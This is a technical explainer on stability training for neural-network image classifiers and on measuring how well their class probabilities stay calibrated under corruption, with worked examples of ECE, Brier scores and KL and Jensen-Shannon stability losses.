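# Stability training and the calibration of class probabilities under input perturbation

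## Class probabilities, small input changes and the idea of stability training

Stability training adds a term to the training objective of a neural-network classifier, which sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes. The term penalises changes in the network's output when the input changes slightly. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method to make image classifiers more reliable on compressed, resized and cropped pictures. Later researchers found that networks trained with such a term, usually on altered images as well, often also give probabilities that match how often they are right.

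### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, its raw score, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score for class k and pₖ is the probability of that class. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose a network gives a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0 for fox, dog and cat. Softmax converts these to 67%, 24% and 9%. The network predicts "fox", and its confidence, the probability of the class it predicts, is 67%. If every score doubles, the prediction is still "fox" but the confidence rises to 87%. A network's confidence can therefore change a lot without changing its accuracy.

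The 67% from this arithmetic is a true probability only if the network is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a forecast of "70% chance of rain". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the same definition for classifiers, with the example that 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Formally, for every confidence level p, the probability that a prediction is correct, given that its confidence is p, should equal p.

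Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so a single image isn't enough to check it. Calibration also doesn't guarantee skill. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but not useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* about classifiers that return the overall class frequencies for every input.

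Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this to the usual label loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower this loss further only by raising the network's confidence. It continues to do so, which makes the network overconfident on new images.

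### What small changes do to the output

Zheng and colleagues give the example of two neighbouring frames from a video of a fox, which a person cannot tell apart. The network's score for "fox" is 27% on one and 63% on the other, so a system that accepts labels above 50% labels the fox in only one frame. They also show a photograph and a compressed copy of it that are about as far apart in the network's internal features as two unrelated photographs. Researchers already knew that tiny worst-case perturbations, which somebody has to search for, could change a network's prediction. Zheng and colleagues showed that ordinary compression, resizing and cropping can change it too.

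The fox frames show instability, which is a different fault from miscalibration. The two frames contain practically the same evidence, so at least one of the scores summarizes it poorly. A network whose scores jump like this could still be calibrated on average, provided that about 27% of the frames it scores at 27% contain a fox. Experiments are needed to determine whether fixing one fault helps with the other.

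Most such experiments use test sets from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). ImageNet-C applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the aim is to test networks on corruptions absent from their training. ImageNet-P contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes slightly at each step, for instance by moving one pixel to the left. It covers 10 kinds of perturbation and is used to measure how often the predicted class changes. For ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, the prediction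 changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time when the picture was gradually changing scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich excluded the probabilities from this measure because networks differ in calibration. The measure therefore doesn't count a drop in the probability of "fox" from 95% to 55%, since the predicted class is still "fox".

Corruption costs a lot of accuracy. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite a rise in error from 22% on the ordinary ImageNet test set to 64% on ImageNet-C. A calibrated network would lower its confidence to match. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether networks do, using 16 corruption types at five severities:

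- On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12.7 percentage points for the median corrupted version of the test set. For a quarter of the versions it was about 29 points or more.
- On ImageNet the corresponding figures were 10.2 and 16.4 points.
- Temperature scaling, a correction fitted on clean held-out images, cut the CIFAR-10 median to 4.9 points but still left a gap of 18 points or more on the worst quarter.

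The last result matters to anyone judging a classifier. Good calibration on clean images does not carry over to corrupted ones.

Confidence does fall, but by too little, so the common summary "accuracy falls while confidence stays high" is a little too strong. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured both on a 50-layer network that sorts ImageNet pictures into 25 broad categories. On clean pictures, its accuracy was 91.0% and its average confidence 93.4%. Corruptions that lowered its accuracy by about 30 points lowered its confidence by 18.6 points on average. By subtraction, the network was then right about 61% of the time, with an average confidence of about 75%.

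Some recent networks start out underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found this on clean ImageNet pictures for three image networks with extensive pretraining (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). As corruption grew worse, the networks' accuracy fell towards their confidence and the calibration error shrank. Confidence still rose relative to accuracy, as it does in older networks, but from a lower starting point. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on about 10,000 skin photographs, calibration error grew alongside classification error, as in older networks. This pattern also persists on the small benchmarks used in much of the work on stability training. In *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026), calibration error on CIFAR-100-C rises steadily with corruption severity for every method compared.

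### The 2016 objective

Zheng and colleagues wanted the network's output to be nearly flat in a small neighbourhood around each natural image. They wrote this as a loss with two parts:

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · D(f(x), f(x′))

In this formula, x is a clean training image, x′ is a perturbed copy of it, and f is the network's output. L₀ is the ordinary label loss. D is the stability loss, which measures the distance between f(x) and f(x′). The paper uses the KL divergence for D when the outputs are class probabilities. The stability weight α sets how much D counts in the total loss.

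In each training step, the program copies each clean image and adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of the copy, with a standard deviation σ that the experimenter chooses. Both versions pass through the same network. The program computes the label loss from the clean output alone and the stability loss from both outputs, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the sum of the two losses. It draws new noise at every step, so the network never receives the same noisy copy twice.

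A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have a stability loss of zero but would be useless, so the label loss is needed to rule it out. The stability loss is needed because the label loss does not limit how sharply the output can change between a training image and very similar images.

Processing two versions of every image roughly doubles the work of the forward pass. To save time, Zheng and colleagues first trained their network normally and added the stability loss only during fine-tuning, when they adjusted just the last fully connected layers. In their experiments, this worked as well as using the full objective on the whole network from the start.

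### The difference from data augmentation

Data augmentation is easy to confuse with stability training because both train on altered copies. Augmentation treats each altered copy as another training example with the original label and computes the label loss on it. The 2016 version of stability training uses the perturbed copy only in the stability loss, which needs no label. *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) notes that its own version of this loss needs no label either.

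Suppose, for example, that a network gives a blurry clean picture a 70% probability of being a fox and gives the noisy copy 40%. Under augmentation, the label loss on the noisy copy is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, and it reaches zero only when the network is 100% sure that the copy is a fox. Augmentation therefore pushes the network towards certainty on pictures that noise has made harder to read. The stability loss only pushes the two outputs to agree, and it reaches zero when they do, at 70% or any other value. Training can close the gap by raising the noisy output or lowering the clean one.

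Zheng and colleagues said they chose the design to avoid underfitting, where a network fits even its main task poorly. Their evidence comes from an image-ranking task. Each test case has a query picture, a similar picture and a less similar one. The score is the number of cases the network ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly, counting only cases where one of the two candidates is among the 30 closest results. Without noise, the network scored 7,312. With noise augmentation at σ = 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the score fell to 6,300, and at σ = 0.2 it fell to 5,065, a loss of almost a third. With stability training, the network scored 7,368, slightly more than the original network.

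That effect is large, but it comes from a single task that isn't classification. Later results are more favorable to noise augmentation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) shows that fine-tuning an ImageNet classifier with Gaussian noise at a well-chosen level is a strong baseline on ImageNet-C, with gains that extend to corruptions other than noise.

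Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. In their Gaussian-noise test, augmentation that never showed the clean originals beat stability training only around the noise level they had chosen as typical of practice. It did worse elsewhere, and at badly chosen settings the network lost much of its accuracy on clean pictures. Using the clean originals half the time limited the damage but also lowered peak performance. Stability training's results varied much less from one setting to another.

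Stability training processes two images for every label it uses, so a perfectly fair comparison with augmentation is difficult. Laermann and colleagues therefore also gave augmentation twice as many passes through the data, but augmentation's best result barely improved. On this evidence, the main advantage of stability training over augmentation is that it depends less on careful tuning. Well-tuned augmentation can match or beat it on the perturbation it was tuned for.

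### What the 2016 experiments measured

For classification, Zheng and colleagues applied their method to Inception, a leading image network of the time, and tested it on ImageNet pictures compressed at different JPEG quality settings. A setting of 10 leaves heavy, visible damage. Top-1 precision is the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is correct, and top-5 precision is the share for which the correct class is among its first five guesses.

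| | Clean | JPEG quality 50 | JPEG quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, ordinary training | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Top-1, stability training | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| Top-5, ordinary training | 93.9% | 92.4% | 83.0% |
| Top-5, stability training | 93.6% | 92.7% | 88.3% |

The differences on clean pictures are within the statistical error of 0.3 points. On heavily compressed pictures, stability training raised top-1 precision by 6.8 points, even though the training copies contained Gaussian noise and no JPEG damage. Image networks have changed a great deal since then, so these numbers are now of historical interest. The method was attractive because it lost little or no precision on clean inputs and helped more as the damage increased.

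Zheng and colleagues measured classification accuracy, triplet ranking and near-duplicate detection, but did not compare confidence with accuracy. A network can improve on all three tasks while its probabilities remain badly calibrated. Later, Hendrycks and colleagues paired a stability loss with mixed augmentations in AugMix and reported lower calibration error on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. Erichson and colleagues claimed well-calibrated class probabilities for NoisyMix, which adds further kinds of augmentation. Both methods changed the training images as well as the loss, so comparing them with ordinary training does not show how much of the improvement came from the stability loss.

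## How to measure calibration on perturbed inputs

Every calibration measure must combine many predictions, and how it combines them affects the result. Lane (2025) counts 82 major metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, but a reader of the work on stability training needs only a few of them.

### Grouping predictions by confidence

The usual procedure sorts a network's test predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins. For each bin b, conf(b) is the average confidence and acc(b) is the share of predictions that are right. With n_b predictions in the bin and N in total, the expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by bin size:

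ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Suppose a network classifies 100 clean pictures. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 47 right, which is 94%. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.75 and gets 36 right, which is 72%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.01 and 0.03, so ECE is 0.02. With noise added to the same pictures, the network's confidence stays the same, but it gets only 38 of the first group and 24 of the second right, or 76% and 48%. The gaps grow to 0.19 and 0.27, and ECE rises to 0.23.

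RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ_b (n_b / N) · (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

The RMS error for the noisy pictures is about 0.233, almost the same as ECE, because the two bins have similar gaps. If one bin had no gap and the other had a gap of 0.46, ECE would still be 0.23, but RMS error would be 0.325. RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, so an RMS figure from one paper and an ECE figure from another are not comparable.

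Neither number shows the direction of the error. The signed gap does:

G = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (conf(b) − acc(b))

The signed gap G equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, so it needs no bins. A positive value means overconfidence, as in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021). Some authors subtract confidence from accuracy instead, including those whose formula Lane reproduces, so it helps to check the sign before reading a table. In the example, G is +0.02 on clean pictures and +0.23 on noisy ones. It matches ECE because the network is overconfident in every bin. When the size of G is smaller than ECE, the network is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. The overconfident part of ECE is then (ECE + G)/2 and the underconfident part is (ECE − G)/2. For instance, if ECE is 0.10 and G is +0.04, the parts are 0.07 and 0.03.

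Overconfidence error counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. *On Mixup Training* (2019) introduced it for high-risk uses, where confident mistakes do the most harm, and therefore also multiplied each gap by the bin's confidence:

OE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · conf(b) · max(conf(b) − acc(b), 0)

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) uses the same name for a version without the factor conf(b). On the noisy pictures, the version with the factor gives 0.19 and the one without it gives 0.23.

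### The Brier score and the problem of useless classifiers

The Brier score needs no bins. In its top-class form, it takes the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong) and averages this over all predictions. Lower is better. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (RMS calibration error)² + refinement

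refinement = Σ_b (n_b / N) · acc(b) · (1 − acc(b))

The split is exact when all the predictions in a bin have the same confidence, as they do here. Refinement is zero if every bin contains only right answers or only wrong ones, and it is largest when every bin contains equal numbers of each. It therefore measures how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

| | Clean pictures | Noisy pictures |
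|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 62% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 85% |
| Signed gap | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| ECE | 0.020 | 0.230 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.022 | 0.233 |
| Overconfidence error (with the confidence factor) | 0.016 | 0.192 |
| Refinement | 0.1290 | 0.2160 |
| Brier score (top class) | 0.1295 | 0.2705 |

Noise raises the Brier score by 0.141, and more than half of that rise (0.087) is in the refinement term. If the network lowered its confidence to 0.76 and 0.48, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would still be 0.216. If a paper reports only a better Brier score on corrupted pictures, its method may have improved the network's accuracy without changing its calibration. *h-calibration* (2025) makes this objection to both the Brier score and the log loss, which is the usual label loss averaged over the test set. One wrong prediction can also dominate the log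 loss, which is infinite if the network gives the correct class a probability of zero.

Calibration error does not measure how accurate a classifier is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a random classifier with nearly uniform outputs is approximately calibrated. With ten classes, its confidence is about 10% and it is right about 10% of the time. A network that drops to chance accuracy under heavy corruption and spreads its probability evenly across the classes would therefore have a very low expected calibration error (ECE).

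The top-class Brier score doesn't catch this either. The random classifier scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, better than the good network's 0.1295 on clean pictures, because its confidence of 0.1 is close to the outcome of 0 on the nine in ten pictures it gets wrong. The problem does show up in the full Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each class's probability and its target, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. On this score, the random classifier gets 0.90 and the good network gets about 0.30 on clean pictures, assuming it spreads its leftover probability evenly over the other nine classes. Some authors also divide by the number of classes, so readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret its Brier score.

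### Sample size and the choice of bins

The clean ECE of 0.02 in the example is not evidence of miscalibration. Even if the network were perfectly calibrated, the number of right answers in each bin would vary by chance, and its ECE would average about 0.037 over many test sets of 100 pictures with these confidences. This chance variation pushes ECE upwards because the formula takes absolute values, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel between bins. The ECE of 0.23 on the noisy pictures is far too large to be due to chance.

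Lane cites simulations in which the better binned estimators needed at least 500 predictions to reliably detect a calibration error of 10 percentage points, and 10,000 to detect an error of 2 points. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an error of one or two points is barely detectable on it, and a ranking of methods that differ by less than that is not very reliable.

ECE also depends on the number of bins. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, so sampling noise inflates ECE, while using fewer means that overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel. Equal-width bins, often 15 of them, leave some nearly empty because image networks rarely give low confidences. Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid this and generally give less biased estimates, but they are very wide where predictions are sparse. Hendrycks and colleagues used bins of 100 predictions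 each.

To remove the upward bias, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, divide the test set into five parts. They fit a correction to the network's probabilities on four parts, and their estimate of calibration error is how much the correction lowers a suitable loss on the fifth. If the network is already calibrated, no correction helps and the estimate is close to zero. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low on average, whereas noise makes ordinary ECE too high. Absolute gaps are easier to estimate than squared gaps because the correction only has to get their direction right.

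To test this, Berta and colleagues took real classifiers for tabular data and redrew the labels from known probabilities, so that they knew the true calibration error. On two-class problems, most estimators fitted to the evaluation data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the held-out estimators. For the absolute gap, however, plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was statistically tied with their default method. Top-class calibration also has two outcomes (right or wrong), so this result mildly supports using plain ECE there, although the benchmark contained no images or corruptions.

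### Why ECE can jump

A stability loss often changes probabilities only slightly, so a measure for judging it shouldn't change sharply in response to slight changes, as ECE can in theory. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs. Suppose they are a picture of a fox and a picture of a dog, equally common, and the network outputs the probability of "fox". If it outputs 50% for both, it is perfectly calibrated, since half of the pictures at 50% are foxes. If the outputs change to 50.1% for the fox and 49.9% for the dog, each output belongs to only one picture and is 49.9 points away from the truth. Exact ECE, which groups only identical outputs, jumps from 0 to 0.499, although no probability moved by more than 0.001.

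The higher figure has some merit, because a network that always gives the correct class a probability of 50.1% is underconfident. But the network is also very close to perfect calibration. Binning doesn't settle which figure is right. With an odd number of equal-width bins, both outputs fall in the middle bin and the error is 0, but with an even number, a boundary separates them and the error is 0.499.

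Błasiok and colleagues propose a different standard, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change in the outputs that would make the network perfectly calibrated:

distance(f) = min over calibrated g of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|

In the example, the true distance from calibration is at most 0.001. Nobody can calculate this distance exactly from outputs and labels alone, and Błasiok and colleagues prove that the best possible estimate is accurate only up to a square. A score of 0.01 can correspond to a true distance anywhere from roughly 0.01 to 0.1.

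One measure that reaches this limit is smooth calibration error. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain how it relates to ECE. Take the difference between outcome y and stated probability p for each input, multiply it by a weight w(p) between −1 and 1, and average. Exact ECE is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. Smooth calibration error allows only weights that change gradually, with a slope of at most 1:

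smooth calibration error = max over gradual w of |average of w(p) · (y − p)|

In the fox example, the error reaches 0.499 only if the weight switches from −1 to 1 between 49.9% and 50.1%. A gradual weight can change by only 0.002 over that distance, so the smooth error is about 0.0005.

Błasiok and colleagues recommend that people who want to keep using bins shift all the boundaries by a random amount and add the average bin width to the binned calibration error. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With 15 bins, the added width is almost 7 percentage points, which makes the bound too loose to separate two good training methods.

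The discontinuity of ECE probably matters little for real networks on the standard image benchmarks. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) built a continuous version of ECE by adding random noise to the raw scores before comparing probabilities with outcomes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it gave nearly the same values as binned ECE for various pretrained networks. The choice of bins is a bigger practical concern. Błasiok and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated. Recalculating ECE with a second bin count takes almost no extra computation and shows whether a ranking depends on the number of bins.

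### Probabilities for the other classes

All the measures so far except the full Brier score and the log loss use only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose a network gives many pictures the probabilities 60% fox, 30% dog and 10% cat, and 60% of these pictures are foxes, 10% are dogs and 30% are cats. Its top-class calibration is perfect, but its probabilities for dogs and cats are swapped. This would matter to anyone whose decision depends on the less likely classes, such as a doctor ruling out a rare but dangerous disease.

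Lane distinguishes three standards:

- Top-label calibration considers only the predicted class. This is what ECE normally measures.
- Class-wise calibration considers each class separately. Of all the pictures given a 30% probability of "dog", 30% should be dogs, whether or not "dog" is the prediction.
- Full calibration, also called canonical, considers the whole list of probabilities at once. Among the pictures given 60% fox, 30% dog and 10% cat, the three animals should occur in exactly those proportions.

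Full calibration implies the other two, but neither implies full calibration. A network can pass the class-wise test because its errors cancel between different lists of class probabilities. Suppose two lists both give "fox" 10%, and the network outputs each for the same number of pictures. If foxes make up 20% of the pictures with the first list and none of those with the second, the average is still 10%.

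The usual class-wise error calculates ECE for each of the K classes and takes the mean:

class-wise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / N) · |freq(b, k) − prob(b, k)|

Here n_bk is the number of pictures in bin b when pictures are sorted into bins by their probability for class k. Within that bin, prob(b, k) is the average probability of class k and freq(b, k) is the share of pictures that belong to it. With 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and so are the gaps between prob(b, k) and freq(b, k), so the average gap looks small however well or badly the network is calibrated. One remedy Lane describes is to leave out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

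Full calibration is even harder to measure, because bins would have to cover every combination of probabilities and most would be empty. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes it as notoriously difficult to estimate and possibly stricter than practice requires. Berta and colleagues ran tests with up to 26 classes, and the one existing estimator they compared overestimated the calibration error in 99% of trials. Their own estimator was the most accurate, but it typically recovered only about 70% of the true absolute error and 30% of the true squared error.

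Research on calibration under changed inputs has mostly examined only the top class. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, compare earlier calibration methods designed for input shifts and find none that handles class-wise or full calibration. The usual evaluation therefore doesn't match stability training, because the stability loss compares all the class probabilities of two images, while the evaluation checks only the top class's probability.

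### Flip rate measures something else

Many of the same papers also report how often the predicted class changes along sequences like those of ImageNet-P. For m sequences of n frames each, the flip probability is

flip probability = (number of adjacent frames with different predicted classes) / (m · (n − 1))

On ImageNet-P, researchers usually divide a network's flip probability by that of AlexNet, an early image network, and call the average over perturbation types the mean flip rate. A mean flip rate of 57% therefore means that the network's predictions flip 57% as often as AlexNet's on average, not that they change in 57% of steps.

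A low flip rate means only that the predicted class is stable under perturbation. A network that predicts "fox" with 99% confidence for every picture never changes its prediction. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is 0.89. Conversely, a network whose predictions flip often can still be calibrated on average.

In real networks too, flip rate alone can fail to predict calibration error. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, predictions flipped in 2.2% of steps for networks trained on worst-case perturbations, against 4.3% for ordinary training. The networks trained on worst-case perturbations had a higher RMS calibration error on clean pictures (11.0% against 5.7%) but a lower one on corrupted pictures (11.9% against 23.0%).

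### An evaluation protocol

Pooling all the corrupted versions of a test set before calculating ECE can hide calibration errors, because errors with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a network has 70% confidence in every prediction, but is right 60% of the time on noisy pictures and 80% of the time on blurred ones. Each version has an ECE of 0.10, but the pooled set has an ECE of zero because the network is right 70% of the time overall. Calculating ECE for each version and then averaging gives the correct 0.10, but doesn't show that the network is overconfident on noisy pictures and underconfident on blurred ones.

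Calibration should be reported separately for each severity for a similar reason. A loss of accuracy doesn't determine how much calibration will worsen. Dong and colleagues prove that calibration carries over from one set of inputs to another if, among inputs with the same predicted probabilities, the average true probabilities are the same in both sets. A network may meet this condition at severity 1 but not at severity 5.

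A sound evaluation would then go as follows:

1. Report the clean test set and each severity from 1 to 5 separately, using the same pictures and the same binning rule throughout. Hendrycks and colleagues plot their ImageNet-C results this way, with clean pictures as severity zero.
2. Put accuracy next to every calibration figure, so that a network with near-uniform outputs can't pass for a good one.
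3. Give the signed gap for each corruption type as well as ECE or RMS error. A method that turns overconfidence into equally large underconfidence leaves ECE unchanged, and only the sign shows what happened.
4. State the number and kind of bins, and estimate the score that luck alone would produce. To do this, keep the network's confidences, draw right and wrong answers at random with those probabilities, and recalculate ECE many times.
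5. Train each network several times from different random starting points and report the spread. Resampling the test pictures shows how much the result depends on the pictures, but it can't show how much another training run would change it. When resampling, keep all the corrupted copies of a picture together, because they are not independent evidence.
6. Choose the stability weight, the perturbation strength and the stopping point without looking at the test corruptions. Someone who tries twenty stability weights and reports the one with the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10-C has tuned the network to that benchmark, even if no corrupted picture entered the training data. Pictures held out from the training set, with perturbations that don't occur in the benchmark, can serve for these choices, and for fitting any later correction such as temperature scaling.

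## Choosing the stability loss: what each distance asks of the probabilities

The stability loss needs a distance D between two lists of class probabilities, one for the clean picture and one for its perturbed copy. Possible distances differ in scale, so a stability weight that works for one can be far too weak for another. They also differ in which of the two predictions they move, which matters for calibration because sometimes the clean prediction is the overconfident one and should become less confident.

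### The candidates on one pair of predictions

Write p for the clean probabilities and q for the perturbed ones. The KL divergence from clean to perturbed is

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero only when the two lists are identical. Swapping p and q gives the reverse KL, which usually has a different value. The symmetrised form is the average of the two. Cross-entropy drops the pₖ inside the logarithm:

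H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each list with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Suppose a network assigns a clean picture probabilities of 90% fox, 7% dog and 3% cat, and a noisy copy 60%, 30% and 10%. The KL from clean to noisy is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.07 ln(0.07/0.3) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.1), or 0.365 − 0.102 − 0.036 = 0.227. The table gives the other distances for the same pair. Its last two columns show the push on the raw score for "fox", meaning how strongly and in which direction gradient descent on the stability loss alone would move that score.

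| Distance | Value | Value if both predictions equal the clean one | Push on clean "fox" score | Push on noisy "fox" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, clean to noisy | 0.227 | 0 | −0.161 | +0.300 |
| Reverse KL | 0.314 | 0 | −0.300 | +0.432 |
| Symmetrised KL | 0.270 | 0 | −0.230 | +0.366 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.613 | 0.386 | +0.092 | +0.300 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.064 | 0 | −0.049 | +0.083 |

Every distance raises the noisy score. All but cross-entropy also lower the clean one, so the two predictions meet somewhere in between.

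The direction of the KL matters most when the clean prediction is very confident. Suppose the model gives the clean picture a 99.9% probability of "fox", with the rest split evenly, and its prediction for the noisy copy is the same as before. The KL from clean to noisy is then 0.503, and it pushes the clean "fox" score by −0.006. The reverse KL is 2.143, and it pushes that score by −0.399. The usual KL, from clean to noisy, therefore leaves a nearly certain clean prediction almost unchanged and mainly adjusts the noisy one, while the reverse KL strongly reduces the clean confidence.

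Laermann and colleagues recommend the usual direction of the KL divergence for noise, where one picture is clearly the undamaged reference. For rotations and similar transformations, where neither version is clearly the original, they found the symmetrised form more effective. They define it as the average of the two directions, whereas *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) defines the symmetric KL as the sum. The sum would be 0.541 here, so the same stability weight would produce twice the penalty.

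### The 2016 formula is cross-entropy

Zheng and colleagues say that they use the KL divergence for classification, but the formula they print is −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ, which is cross-entropy. The two differ by the entropy of the clean prediction, H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ:

H(p, q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

In the example, the cross-entropy of 0.613 is the sum of the KL divergence, 0.227, and the entropy of the clean prediction, 0.386. If the noisy prediction moves to match the clean one, the KL falls to zero but the cross-entropy falls only to 0.386. The cross-entropy can fall further only if the predictions become sharper. If both move to 98% fox, 1.5% dog and 0.5% cat, the KL is still zero and the cross-entropy drops to 0.109.

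This explains the odd sign in the table. With the noisy prediction held fixed, cross-entropy is a weighted average of −ln 0.6, −ln 0.3 and −ln 0.1, with the clean probabilities as weights. It is smallest when all the weight is on −ln 0.6, the term for "fox". The loss therefore pushes the clean prediction towards 100% fox, away from the noisy prediction it is supposed to match. It would do the same if the leading class were wrong. *Meta Soft Label Generation for Noisy Labels* (2020) adds an entropy loss to make predictions peak on a single class. In stability training the same effect would be unintended, and bad for a network that is already overconfident.

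How bad the effect is depends on the stability weight. If the picture is a fox, the label loss pushes the clean "fox" score up by 0.10. Zheng and colleagues report good results with a stability weight of 0.01, at which the cross-entropy term adds about 0.001 to that push. At a weight of 1, the top of the range they searched, it adds 0.092 and nearly doubles the push. Their diagram shows both outputs going into the stability loss and no step that would block the effect.

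Misprints of this kind are easy to copy into code. Laermann and colleagues use the true KL but print one version of it with a stray minus sign. Minimising that version would train the network to make its predictions for the clean and perturbed inputs more different. To catch both errors, it is enough to check that the loss is zero for two identical predictions and +0.227 for the fox example.

### Stopping the gradient through the clean output

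Training software can treat the clean output as a constant when it computes the gradient of the stability loss, which is called stopping or detaching the gradient. The clean prediction then serves as a fixed target, like a label. *Unsupervised Adversarial Detection without Extra Model* (2023) points out that cross-entropy and KL have the same gradient in ordinary training on given labels. The same holds here because the entropy of a fixed target is constant. Stopping the gradient therefore makes the 2016 formula and the true KL train the network identically, which removes the sharpening.

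Stopping the gradient also removes the downward push on the clean score. The loss then closes the gap between the two predictions by moving the noisy one, although the clean one may also shift because both come from the same weights. This protects clean predictions from poor perturbed copies, but it also passes faults in the clean prediction to the noisy one. Suppose a network is 90% confident on clean pictures and right 80% of the time. If training matches the noisy predictions to the clean ones, the network will also be 90% confident on noisy pictures, where it is probably right less than 80% of the time. A KL loss with the gradient left on would at least let the noisy copies lower the clean confidence. A paper that reports "KL consistency" without stating whether it stops the gradient omits a detail that affects calibration.

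### Jensen-Shannon with two or more predictions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence in AugMix with three predictions, one for the clean picture and two for altered copies. The general form for M predictions with weights πᵢ that add up to 1 is

JS(p₁, …, p_M) = Σᵢ πᵢ KL(pᵢ‖m), where m = Σᵢ πᵢ pᵢ

The divergence also equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. Suppose the fox picture has a second noisy copy with the probabilities 80%, 15% and 5%. The average of the three predictions is 76.7%, 17.3% and 6%, and the divergence with equal weights is 0.044. This is lower than the two-way figure of 0.064 because the new prediction lies between the other two.

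Hendrycks and colleagues interpret the divergence by imagining that one of the three predictions is picked at random and a class is drawn from it. The divergence is the average amount of information the class alone gives about which prediction it came from. If all three predictions are identical, the class gives none.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore can't exceed the logarithm of the number of predictions, which is ln 2 = 0.69 for two and ln 3 = 1.10 for three. Hendrycks and colleagues give the logarithm of the number of classes as the limit, which is also correct but much looser for ImageNet, at 6.9. KL divergence has no upper limit. Erichson and colleagues add that the square root of the two-way Jensen-Shannon divergence is a true metric. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so two predictions that are both close to a third can't be far from each other.

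The limit on the Jensen-Shannon divergence also makes it weak at correcting confident errors. If a two-class network gives the clean picture 99.9% fox and the noisy copy 99.9% dog, the KL divergence is 6.9 and pushes the noisy copy's "fox" score up by 0.998. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.685, almost at its maximum, and pushes the score up by only 0.003. This prevents a copy that no longer looks like a fox from dominating training, but it also means the stability loss does almost nothing to correct the network when the copy is still plainly a fox.

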